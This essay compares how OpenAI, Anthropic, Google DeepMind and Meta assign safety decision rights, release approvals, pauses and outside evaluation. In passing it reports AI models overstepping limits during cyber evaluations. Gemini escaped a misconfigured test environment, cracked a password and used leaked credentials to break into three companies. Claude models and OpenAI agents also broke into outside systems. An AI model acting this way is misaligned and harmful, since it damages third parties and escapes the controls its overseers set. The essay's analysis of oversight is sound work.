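David Robinson resigned, and on 3 October The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. These public reports, known as system cards, describe how a model did in safety tests.

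Robinson objects to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports his objection that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable. The first claim is almost true by definition, since a company that learns from failures has to have some. Altman has long defended the method, arguing that early public use exposes flaws while there is still time to correct them. He and Robinson mainly disagree about whether the failures will stay small enough to learn from.

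The attack on Hugging Face supports Robinson's view, but it came out of an internal evaluation, not a product release, so stricter release rules would not have helped. If trial and error is the problem, OpenAI was also relying on it in its own research.

Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes two changes he proposes. First, AI companies should rely more on safety expertise from other fields, and he mentions nuclear power and aviation as models for the necessary safeguards. Second, before building significantly more capable systems, they need new science to ensure that such models "will make safe choices when we aren't looking". The second change would stop much current work until somebody judged the science good enough, and the quoted passages don't say who should judge it. In those passages, he doesn't ask for a veto or a different reporting line.

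OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It had done both that summer and autumn. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests is the better example, because the August pause came only after the attack.

Robinson worked on OpenAI's safety systems team, where he led safety transparency, the work of telling the public about tests and safeguards. Several outlets wrongly called him the head of the team, a role Saachi Jain had held on an interim basis since July. The error makes it look as if OpenAI had lost two heads of safety systems in three months, and as if the person responsible for the safeguards had declared them inadequate. Robinson was well placed to comment on the safeguards because he had seen the evidence for a dozen launches, but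 nothing in the coverage suggests that he could have stopped one.

Korbak's post is confusing in a similar way. He wrote that he was called into a meeting with OpenAI's "head of safety" and told that the company no longer trusted him. He probably meant Jain, whom a spokesperson had called head of safety in August, but he could have meant Glaese. Only two managers held the posts in question, Jain and her boss, but a reader who took every title literally would count three around 1 October: a head of safety who dismissed a researcher, a head of safety systems who resigned and a vice-president of research and safety who stayed on.

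### Reaching the board without going through research

Besides going to Compliance, employees can talk to a director, as Balesni did. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports the three researchers' claim that they had talked to board members and top executives about their outside contacts, though if so, this did not prevent their dismissal.

An earlier case went worse, by the employee's account. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team, wrote a memo warning that spies could steal OpenAI's technology and shared it with the board after a major security incident. He says human resources gave him an official warning for this, according to thezvi in *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, officially for leaking information in a document he had shared with outside researchers. He says the company told him that it dismissed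 him rather than warning him again because of the security memo. The present policy forbids retaliation for concerns raised in good faith, so OpenAI could hardly justify such a warning today.

Other employees had raised security concerns with the board before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors, so going to the board did not guarantee change.

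The research line also has some influence over what happens to staff accused of misconduct. Under the policy, the investigator reports the findings to "the appropriate manager" and the two agree on any disciplinary action. For the three researchers, that manager was presumably Glaese or someone under her, although OpenAI has not said who made the decision. The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly, but it isn't known whether the Safety and Security Committee answered separately or asked to see the evidence against the researchers.

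## Anthropic: a named officer, the chief executive and an outside trust

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer to put one person in charge of carrying it out. OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, puts no single executive in charge. An outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of Anthropic's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company.

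The policy changes often. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions since September 2023, four of which took effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026. At that pace, the company may well have replaced the latest of these, version 3.3, by December.

### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, committed the company to keeping the post and set out its duties. The officer approved training and release decisions that depended on the policy's tests, checked major contracts against the policy and made sure the work had enough resources. The officer also received reports of breaches and had to tell the board promptly about any that created a serious risk of catastrophe.

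The officer was also responsible for deciding what the policy meant when its wording was unclear. OpenAI's framework doesn't assign this task to anyone. Having a named officer meant people knew whom to ask, although Anthropic was still interpreting its own rules.

According to the website AI Productivity, Jared Kaplan, a cofounder and the chief science officer, took over the post in October 2024 from Sam McCandlish, another cofounder, who remained chief technology officer. Both men therefore held the post alongside a senior technical job. The company was also hiring someone to lead its responsible scaling work, presumably because neither could do it full-time.

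Kaplan was still chief science officer in February 2026, when he explained the new version of the policy to Time magazine. It is less certain that he was still Responsible Scaling Officer then, or is now. A review of version 3.0 by the blogger thezvi provides some indirect evidence, since it lists the chief science officer among those whose approval the policy requires. This most likely refers to Kaplan as Responsible Scaling Officer.

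Version 2.2 didn't lay down who appoints or dismisses the officer. In an ordinary company the chief executive would do both, subject to the board. Kaplan is better protected than most executives because he is one of seven cofounders who together control just over half the votes on most shareholder matters. But the protection comes from being a founder, and a successor hired from outside would not inherit it. (Whether a head of research can judge research independently is a separate question.)

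### Who decided before version 3.0

Under version 2.2 of the policy, staff tested a model and wrote a report on whether it had come close to a dangerous capability. The report went to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The two decided together whether the model had crossed a threshold and whether Anthropic could release it. Read literally, the policy gave the officer a veto, because both had to agree. OpenAI has no comparable veto, and its Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations.

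Before releasing a model, Amodei and the officer had to share their decision and the report behind it with the board and the Trust, but they didn't need permission from either. Changes to the policy itself needed the board's approval, after consultation with the Trust.

The policy was best known for its promise to pause training. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could no longer keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls this a binary trigger.

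Version 3.0 abandoned a real commitment, but Anthropic had already softened it by 2025. If a model needed stronger safeguards that the company couldn't put in place at once, Anthropic promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until it could. Stopping was the fallback if interim measures failed. The policy also allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without comparable safeguards.

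### What version 3.0 changed

Since February 2026 the policy has relied on two kinds of publication. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out the company's safety goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months assesses the danger from all its models together. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, each Risk Report must cover overall risk and marginal risk, and give the company's reasons for continuing. Marginal risk is the danger Anthropic's models add to what other companies' models already create.

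If a decision to proceed depends partly on marginal risk, the board and the Trust must both approve it. Suppose Anthropic had the test result from the invented case of Harrow, in which one tester got past the safeguards and obtained 11 usable answers about a pathogen. Amodei and Kaplan might argue that a rival's model already gives the same help, so releasing theirs would make little difference. They could be right, but a company in a hurry would also be quick to make this argument, and two bodies outside management would have to accept it. If they concluded instead that an attack requiring two days of expert effort was unrealistic, and that the risk was acceptable in itself, this requirement wouldn't apply.

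| Who | Version 2.2 | Versions 3.0 to 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Approved training and release decisions with the chief executive | Approval needed for large capability advances, if thezvi's "CSO" is the officer |
| Chief executive | Decided with the officer | Approval needed for large capability advances |
| Board | Told before a release; approved policy changes | Must approve if the case relies on marginal risk |
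| Trust | Told before a release; consulted on policy changes | Must approve if the case relies on marginal risk; can request outside review |

The Trust gained the most. Under version 3.2, from April 2026, the Trust can request an external review of a Risk Report. Anthropic must get the Trust's approval for the reviewers it selects and must brief the Trust regularly. These powers are useful because the trustees are part-time and could otherwise learn about a model only from the people who want to release it.

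Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pause was competition. Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy document, Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models. The company also thought that its first policies had failed to create agreement about how dangerous particular models were, and that governments had been slow to act, according to thezvi's summary of its review in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

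In the same post, thezvi replies that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on in making important decisions, presumably including decisions to work there. He thinks this makes future agreements harder, both between companies and with governments, though he gives the company credit for announcing the change before it had to break the old rule. Holden Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the specific commitments but later argued inside the company for the new version, maintains that they were a mistake from the start.

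Both can be right, because a promise can be unwise and still bind the company that benefited from making it. In thezvi's view, the new rules may not restrain anybody in practice, because Anthropic can rewrite them at any time and the design rests on trust. He does count the required approvals among the most important parts. The approvals can force an argument among several people, which has some value, but they set no level of risk at which those people must refuse.

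### Reporting a breach

Under version 2.2, staff could anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the officer. A report about the officer's own conduct could go to a member of the board. Anthropic revised its rules on such reports in February 2026 and published them in March. The revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

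The informal route could be the most useful part, because an employee who isn't sure about a rule may be reluctant to accuse anyone. But version 3.0 also left employees with less to report. A researcher could once complain that the company was training a model without the safeguards its policy required. A breach is harder to show when the rule requires a well-argued report.

Anthropic has admitted breaches before. In a voluntary and fairly detailed disclosure in October 2024, it said it had completed one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company assessed the breach itself and judged that the risk had been minimal. It then relaxed the deadline it had missed, extending the interval between tests from three months to six.

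### The Trust, the founders and the board

Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the company added a class of shares, Class T, which only the Trust holds. These shares earn no money but let the trustees elect directors, and the number they could elect grew over time.

The company filed its prospectus in October 2026 and listed its shares on 19 November. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors", who make up a majority of the board. Founder LLC, the cofounders' company, owns one share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Amodei is a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president,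 chairs the board.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, asks who can say no when safety and commercial interests conflict. The Trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so it has to work through directors. On a hypothetical board of seven, the Trust would elect four directors, and all four would have to vote against the chief executive if the other three supported him. The trustees could replace a director who refused, but that is slow, while a release decision may take only days.

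The Trust's powers aren't permanent either. In the original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change them without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's analysis of the prospectus, concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees support them. Employees vote on such matters through Class E shares, and how many votes they get depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity.

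So in a serious dispute, whether the trustees kept their powers would depend on the staff. Anthropic's employees have a formal vote, which OpenAI's staff lacked when they rebelled over Altman's dismissal in 2023. A founder as popular as Altman was could use that vote to defeat the Trust, but the Trust would keep its powers if the staff were divided.

If fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The founders' and employees' special shares disappear when it ends. The Trust would then be much harder to overrule.

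The trustees appoint their own successors. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026. Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, followed in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, is the chair. The trust looks to thezvi like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The membership partly supports his view, although trustees who can call for outside review don't need to run the tests themselves.

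The board also has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, whom the Trust had appointed to the board, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article in The Standard, names them but doesn't describe the committee's powers, so it is unclear whether the committee can halt a release, as OpenAI's can.

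### The teams below them

Reuters describes the top of Anthropic's structure in detail but nothing below the board. The company's safety work is divided among five groups: alignment science, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), safeguards, the frontier red team (which probes models for dangerous abilities) and security. It is unclear whom the heads of these groups report to. The research groups may well report to Kaplan, though this is a guess from his title of chief science officer. If they do, he would manage some of the people whose findings he had to judge as Responsible Scaling Officer.

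In October 2024 Anthropic described plans for an Executive Risk Council, sponsored by senior management, to oversee its security programmes. It also planned to have the security team review infrastructure changes, and to require more than one person to authorise access to model weights. These last two measures would create modest decision rights, since an engineer would need someone else's agreement before acting. The company called the plans non-binding, and they don't show which of them it carried out.

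The best-documented change in a safety post is still the handover from McCandlish to Kaplan. Both are cofounders, and no interim officer served between them.

### Who decided on the pauses of 2026?

In the summer of 2026 it emerged that Claude models had broken into the systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused for several weeks its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by reward. It also transferred about 150 engineers.

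It is unclear which person or body at Anthropic made these decisions. The strongest clue is the transfer of 150 engineers, nearly 3% of the roughly 5,300 people Anthropic employed at the end of September. The head of a single team could hardly move so many people, which suggests that Amodei or someone close to him made that decision. Someone much less senior could have paused evaluations.

The policy doesn't settle who should have decided. In version 3.1, issued in April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought appropriate, even if the policy didn't require it. But this doesn't give anyone else the right to demand a pause, so a researcher who wants one has to persuade management.

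Anthropic first told Congress in a letter that a misconfiguration had caused the incidents and that they weren't evidence of misaligned goals, a claim it later walked back. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that includes the letter. Calvin also objects that Anthropic's second, weaker framework has no binding rules on using models inside the company. Amodei replied at length, citing among other things a delay in releasing the Mythos model that cost the company money.

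The policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In an amendment to the prospectus on 10 November, the company stated that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, that model had probably not met it. Zinner (2026) observes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the amendment is about where the research is going. Under version 2.2, Amodei and the officer would have made such a determination, but the quoted sentence doesn't specify who made this one.

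Three weeks later Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. A newly trained model that advances the frontier also may not work on building its successors for 14 days, except on safety. Amodei said that no incident had triggered the training delay and that it would last longer if Anthropic wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

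The six-week delay is the strongest evidence against critics who thought the company would never slow down alone once it had dropped the promise. thezvi had inferred from the prospectus that, apart from the evaluators, Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. The delay is limited, but Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It doesn't show that anyone could have forced him to wait. He announced the delay, and it is unclear whether Kaplan, the board or the Trust asked for it.

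### Outside evaluators with employee-like access

In September Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI then matched the pledge. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes the commitment, under which the evaluators are to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models.

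Anthropic began to do this within about a month. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive such access. Six METR employees got company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture.

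The terms on which outside evaluators can publish matter more than whether they get office space. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of evaluator. At the lowest level, groups such as SecureBio, which works on biological risks, need Anthropic's approval before they publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. METR, the only evaluator at the top level, also has employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

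SE Gyges had argued a month earlier, before the terms came out, that METR could not be a meaningful check because it had too few people, its staff had close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it granted. METR had disclosed those ties, and that it shared a research centre with some AI company employees. The right to publish partly addresses the concern about revocation, because cutting off METR's access after a critical report would be embarrassing and very visible. But METR can still only inform the public and advise the company, and has no power to stop a training run. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners work for an agency that can give the bank orders.

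Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the evaluators were at work by the end of November. He now wants embedded evaluators to be one of five elements of federal legislation on frontier AI. Depending on its wording, such a law could take away the company's power to end the arrangement.

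## Google DeepMind: review councils inside a large corporation

Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, is the AI laboratory of Google, a subsidiary of the publicly traded company Alphabet. Sundar Pichai runs both Google and Alphabet, so DeepMind's management answers to him, and he answers to Alphabet's directors. Anthropic's policy named the people who had to agree before a release, whereas DeepMind uses councils and review forums and has published more about what they discuss than about which of them can block a release.

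### The two councils

Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* web page describes two councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, the company's public rules for its AI work. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility, co-chair it. The AGI Safety Council works on extreme risks from powerful future systems. Shane Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, leads it.

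These names come from a March 2026 version of the page. A large reorganisation followed that August, so it isn't certain that all three still chair the councils in December. The page doesn't list any other members.

By this description, the Responsibility and Safety Council advises research and product teams. Nothing on the page gives either council the right to approve or stop a project. In practice they may have more power, because a team that ignored the Responsibility and Safety Council would be ignoring the chief operating officer. That influence would come from Ibrahim's rank and could shrink if someone more junior became chair.

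Google can also change the standard that the council applies. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that in February 2025 Google dropped from its AI Principles a promise not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. A weapons project that the council would previously have had to call a breach could then pass its review, even though the council's remit had not changed.

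### Who approves a model that crosses a threshold

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, was the latest version on the company's *Frontier Safety* page in late July. It has two kinds of threshold. A model reaches a critical capability level when it has the minimum abilities needed to cause severe harm if nobody adds safeguards. Tracked capability levels are lower and cover harm that is significant but not severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, lists these lower levels as one of the two main changes in this version. The thresholds concern weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research done by AI, and models that might evade human control.

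Staff test a new model before its first release outside the company. Each critical level has a lower alert threshold, meant to warn staff before a model reaches the critical level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. Most plans consist of safeguards, but staff may instead move the alert threshold if the model is far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. The framework doesn't mention anyone who must approve the plan at this step.

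Once a model has reached a threshold, staff assess how much risk remains with the safeguards in place. If the threshold is a critical level, they also prepare a safety case. The company may release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" determines that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The rules for approval don't identify this function. The framework's one-paragraph governance section states that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" but doesn't list them. When it announced version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) promised "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" but didn't say who would make them. Version 2.0, from February 2025, gave the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council as examples of bodies that would approve a response plan. The same councils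 may still approve these plans, but an outsider can no longer tell from the approval rules.

On paper, a release must wait for approval from whoever holds this decision right. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, the requirement covers only releases outside the company, so staff may, without approval, keep using and developing a model that has crossed the threshold for biological weapons. For AI research and loss of control, it also covers internal uses that Google considers high-risk, but not further training.

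Google sets a security condition for further development, since thieves could steal even an unreleased model. It recommends a level of protection for each critical threshold. But it may judge its existing protection adequate, for instance because that protection matches what other companies have for similar models.

The approving body may also consider marginal risk, including whether a rival's public model is just as dangerous and has weaker safeguards. Anthropic can rely on that kind of argument only if its board and its Trust accept it, but at Google an unnamed internal body can accept it alone.

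### Where Google's authority begins

Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) gives the clearest account of who approves what. DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". Google separately reviews products built on those models through central risk reviews and forums for particular applications.

The division makes sense because a product can add risks that the model alone doesn't have. Once Google let Gemini carry out tasks in its Chrome browser, the model could spend a user's money or post in their name, so Google requires the user to confirm payments and posts. A DeepMind researcher who thought this safeguard too weak would presumably have to persuade the people reviewing Chrome, because DeepMind's approval covers only the model.

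A third council, the AGI Futures Council, consists of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board, and makes recommendations on long-term opportunities and risks. It gives some directors a regular chance to hear about safety, but Google doesn't describe it as approving launches.

| Body | Leaders or members named | Power as described |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Ibrahim and King (March 2026) | Evaluates and advises |
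| AGI Safety Council | Legg (March 2026) | Works to guard against extreme risks |
| Launch Review forum | None | Approves model releases |
| AGI Futures Council | Google managers and Alphabet directors, not by name | Recommends |
| "Appropriate governance function" | None in the approval rules | Accepts or rejects the remaining risk |

The last function may be the Launch Review forum under another name, which would be the simplest arrangement, or it may be one of the councils, with the forum acting on its verdict. The two documents don't connect them.

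Google's authority is clearer in contracts. Nolan reports that in April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had worked on DeepMind's AI safety team for more than two years, resigned in June and wrote that he had argued against the deal internally for months. He had also tried to win over Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

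The Responsibility and Safety Council's remit includes collaborations, so it may have reviewed the contract, but Nolan doesn't mention the council. The employees' choice of Pichai suggests they thought the decision was his.

### A new head of DeepMind, and the safety teams below him

In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) told staff on 5 August that Demis Hassabis was stepping back from running DeepMind. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice-president, reporting to Pichai. According to The Free Press Journal's *With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum*, he oversees Gemini model development, frontier research, and the teams for the Gemini app and for developers.

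A safety dispute that lower levels can't settle therefore goes to the executive responsible for both the model and the app. He took over under pressure because Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Pichai is the next person up. Hassabis can advise, but DeepMind no longer has its own chief executive.

Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that this amounted to Google partly absorbing the laboratory. A Google spokesperson replied that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. The formal change may matter less than the engineers fear, because some of it had already happened. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that oversight of Gemini had gradually moved to Kavukcuoglu. One of the engineers had also seen reporting lines move away from Hassabis for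 a while.

It is harder to establish who runs the safety research. In August 2024 Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan wrote in an online post that their AGI Safety and Alignment team was part of a wider safety organisation under Dragan. It also included Gemini Safety, which trained the then-current Gemini models to behave safely. Shah helped lead the AGI team, and Legg was its executive sponsor. Dragan was therefore responsible for both long-term alignment research and the safety of the current product, which OpenAI had kept in separate teams.

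More recent evidence is limited. SiliconANGLE (2025) credits the September 2025 announcement of the framework to Dragan, King and Four Flynn but doesn't give their titles. Raj reports in *Google DeepMind researcher quits, says AI may cause 'immense harm'* that Josh Engels left the AGI safety team around late August 2026 and was joining METR, so the team existed at least until then. It is unclear whether Dragan and Shah still hold their posts, and whether Dragan reports to Kavukcuoglu directly or through Legg.

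The responsibility staff are a separate group. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported on 28 August that Google was moving a team of roughly 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. The move was part of a wider reorganisation due in early September. It is unclear whether Google completed it as planned.

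Google argued for the opposite in 2024, when *Building for our AI future* announced that the company was moving Responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". OpenAI's research chief gave a similar reason in July 2026 for putting safety under research. If being close to the models was the right reason in 2024, the new arrangement has a drawback, and the staff appear to think so. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports fears that the team will lose access and independence, and become worse at detecting threats.

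In global affairs, the team would lose independence as well as access, though the loss of independence is less obvious. It would no longer work for the people whose models it judges, which by itself would make it more independent, and the executives above it would have little reason to care whether a launch slips by a week. But those executives have to defend the models to governments, which gives them a strong reason to care how a bad test result is worded.

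DIGITIMES doesn't name the team's leader. King is the most likely candidate, given her title. If she does lead it, a chair of the Responsibility and Safety Council may now work outside DeepMind.

None of these accounts describes a senior safety post at DeepMind as interim or vacant. But they don't include a full list of posts, and Google could easily have filled one temporarily without announcing it.

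### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, Google's equivalent of OpenAI's system cards. Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card in mid-April, and critics objected that it didn't mention the Frontier Safety Framework.

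In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it made at the Seoul summit. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through rigorous safety checks.

The dispute is mostly about what counts as a release. Google treated an experimental version as a way to collect feedback before the real launch, while its critics thought the risk began when the public could use the model. The critics have the better argument, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack can get it from an experimental model too. The current framework is closer to their position, since it requires an assessment before a new model's first external deployment, except in low-risk cases such as deployment to a small number of trusted testers. But that rule only covers testing, so a company can follow it and still publish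 the results late.

Doshi's explanation also suggests that the publication date depended on a product decision. If the card was due only at general availability, whoever decided to label the model experimental also decided, in effect, that the public would wait for the safety results. The councils may have agreed to this, but Doshi, who defended it in public, ran the product.

Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3. According to the *Progress Report*, the company accompanied the launch with a report explaining how it had tested the model against the critical levels and why it considered the model safe to deploy.

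### The test incident of May 2026

In May 2026 Gemini broke into three companies' systems while the security firm Irregular was testing the model's hacking skills for Google. This became public in September. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* summarises what Google told the Wall Street Journal. The model had to get information from a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. A misconfigured test environment let the model reach the internet, where it cracked a password and entered the real company's service. In two other runs it searched for the name, found login details for other companies in public repositories and used them.

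Google didn't regard the break-ins as misalignment, because Gemini stopped each time it detected that it had entered a real service. Google also saw no need for public disclosure, because the companies had suffered no harm. It had informed them, and Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that Google had also notified the authorities.

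The first reason is partly convincing, because a model that stops on its own is safer than the OpenAI agents that went on to attack Hugging Face. But Gemini stopped only after it had gained access, and Google named neither the model nor the companies, which makes its account hard to check.

The second reason is weaker, because other AI companies could have used the information too, not just the victims. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also had Irregular test their models, and all three had similar incidents. It is unclear when Google learned of its own incident. If it knew in May, an early warning might have led the others to check their test environments before the summer.

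Google also stayed silent after Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins at the end of July. By then the subject was public, and a disclosure would have harmed Google less.

No published account identifies who decided against disclosure. Google's security organisation probably handled at least the repair, since Heather Adkins, the company's vice-president for security engineering, explained how Google and Irregular had changed the tests. Security engineers routinely respond to a break-in by telling the victims and fixing the fault, and may see no reason to tell anyone else if no harm was done. Alignment researchers would be more likely to treat the same break-in as evidence about how models behave, which other developers also need. If security staff made the decision under their usual rules, the AGI Safety Council may never have had a say.

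## Meta and xAI: what can be known when little is published

Google describes its councils at length but doesn't name the body that accepts a model's remaining risk. Meta gives the positions of the people who approve a release but doesn't name all of them. At xAI, which builds the Grok models, even the positions are hard to identify.

A company that hasn't publicly named a head of safety may not have one, or may have appointed one without announcing it. The difference matters because an unannounced head may still be able to delay a release. Lawsuits, remarks by former staff and job titles in technical reports sometimes show which is more likely.

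### Meta's safety teams since 2023

In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team. Most of its members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. OpenAI said much the same when it disbanded its Superalignment team six months later. The work may well have continued in both cases, but without a manager whose only job was to lead it.

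Meta has a separate process for reviewing changes to its apps. In May 2025 NPR, citing internal documents, reported that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews, which until then had mostly needed a human reviewer's approval. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, with a list of risks and conditions for launch. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complex issues.

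If Meta is right about that, much depends on who decides which launches are low-risk. If a product manager answers the questionnaire optimistically, a human reviewer might never see the launch. These reviews dealt with features of Instagram or WhatsApp rather than tests for help with biological weapons, so they provide little evidence of how Meta judges its most capable models. But Meta's rules for those models also rely on a mandatory company-wide risk review of new launches, and the passage about it leaves out how much of the review people carry out.

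Meta's present AI organisation dates from June 2025, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, put the company's AI work under a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. He appointed Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data-labelling company Scale AI, as Meta's first chief AI officer, according to Fortune (2025). TBPN Digest's *Meta restructures AI under Alex Wang* (2025) adds that Wang reported to Zuckerberg and that Nat Friedman led the work of putting AI into Meta's products. TBPN Digest is a weak source, but the reporting line it describes is plausible because a chief AI officer would normally report to the chief executive.

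The safety staff work inside the same unit. In its reports on the Muse Spark models, Meta credits a "Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team" in Superintelligence Labs, and an AI security team. The first team's name suggests that Meta has combined severe-risk testing and alignment research, which OpenAI kept in separate teams.

In June 2026 Meta hired the three founders of Virtue AI, a security startup, and other members of its staff (Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026)). Two of the founders, Bo Li and Dawn Song, were to report to Friedman, and the third, Sanmi Koyejo, to Rob Fergus, the head of Meta's FAIR research laboratory, according to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*. Meta therefore planned to place the founders under a product executive and a research executive, although its own rules make a director of alignment and risk responsible for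 severe risks.

The arrangement lasted about four months. On 2 October, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta was letting the whole group go. A spokesperson attributed this to clashing work styles and said Superintelligence Labs remained focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk. The coverage does not suggest a dispute over a particular model, but the spokesperson's explanation is too vague to rule one out, and the coverage includes no account from the founders.

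### Who approves a release at Meta

Meta's frontier safety framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is in its second version. The company announced it on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* and was still applying it in July. It covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and Meta uses it to rate each model's risk at one of three levels (critical, high, and moderate or lower).

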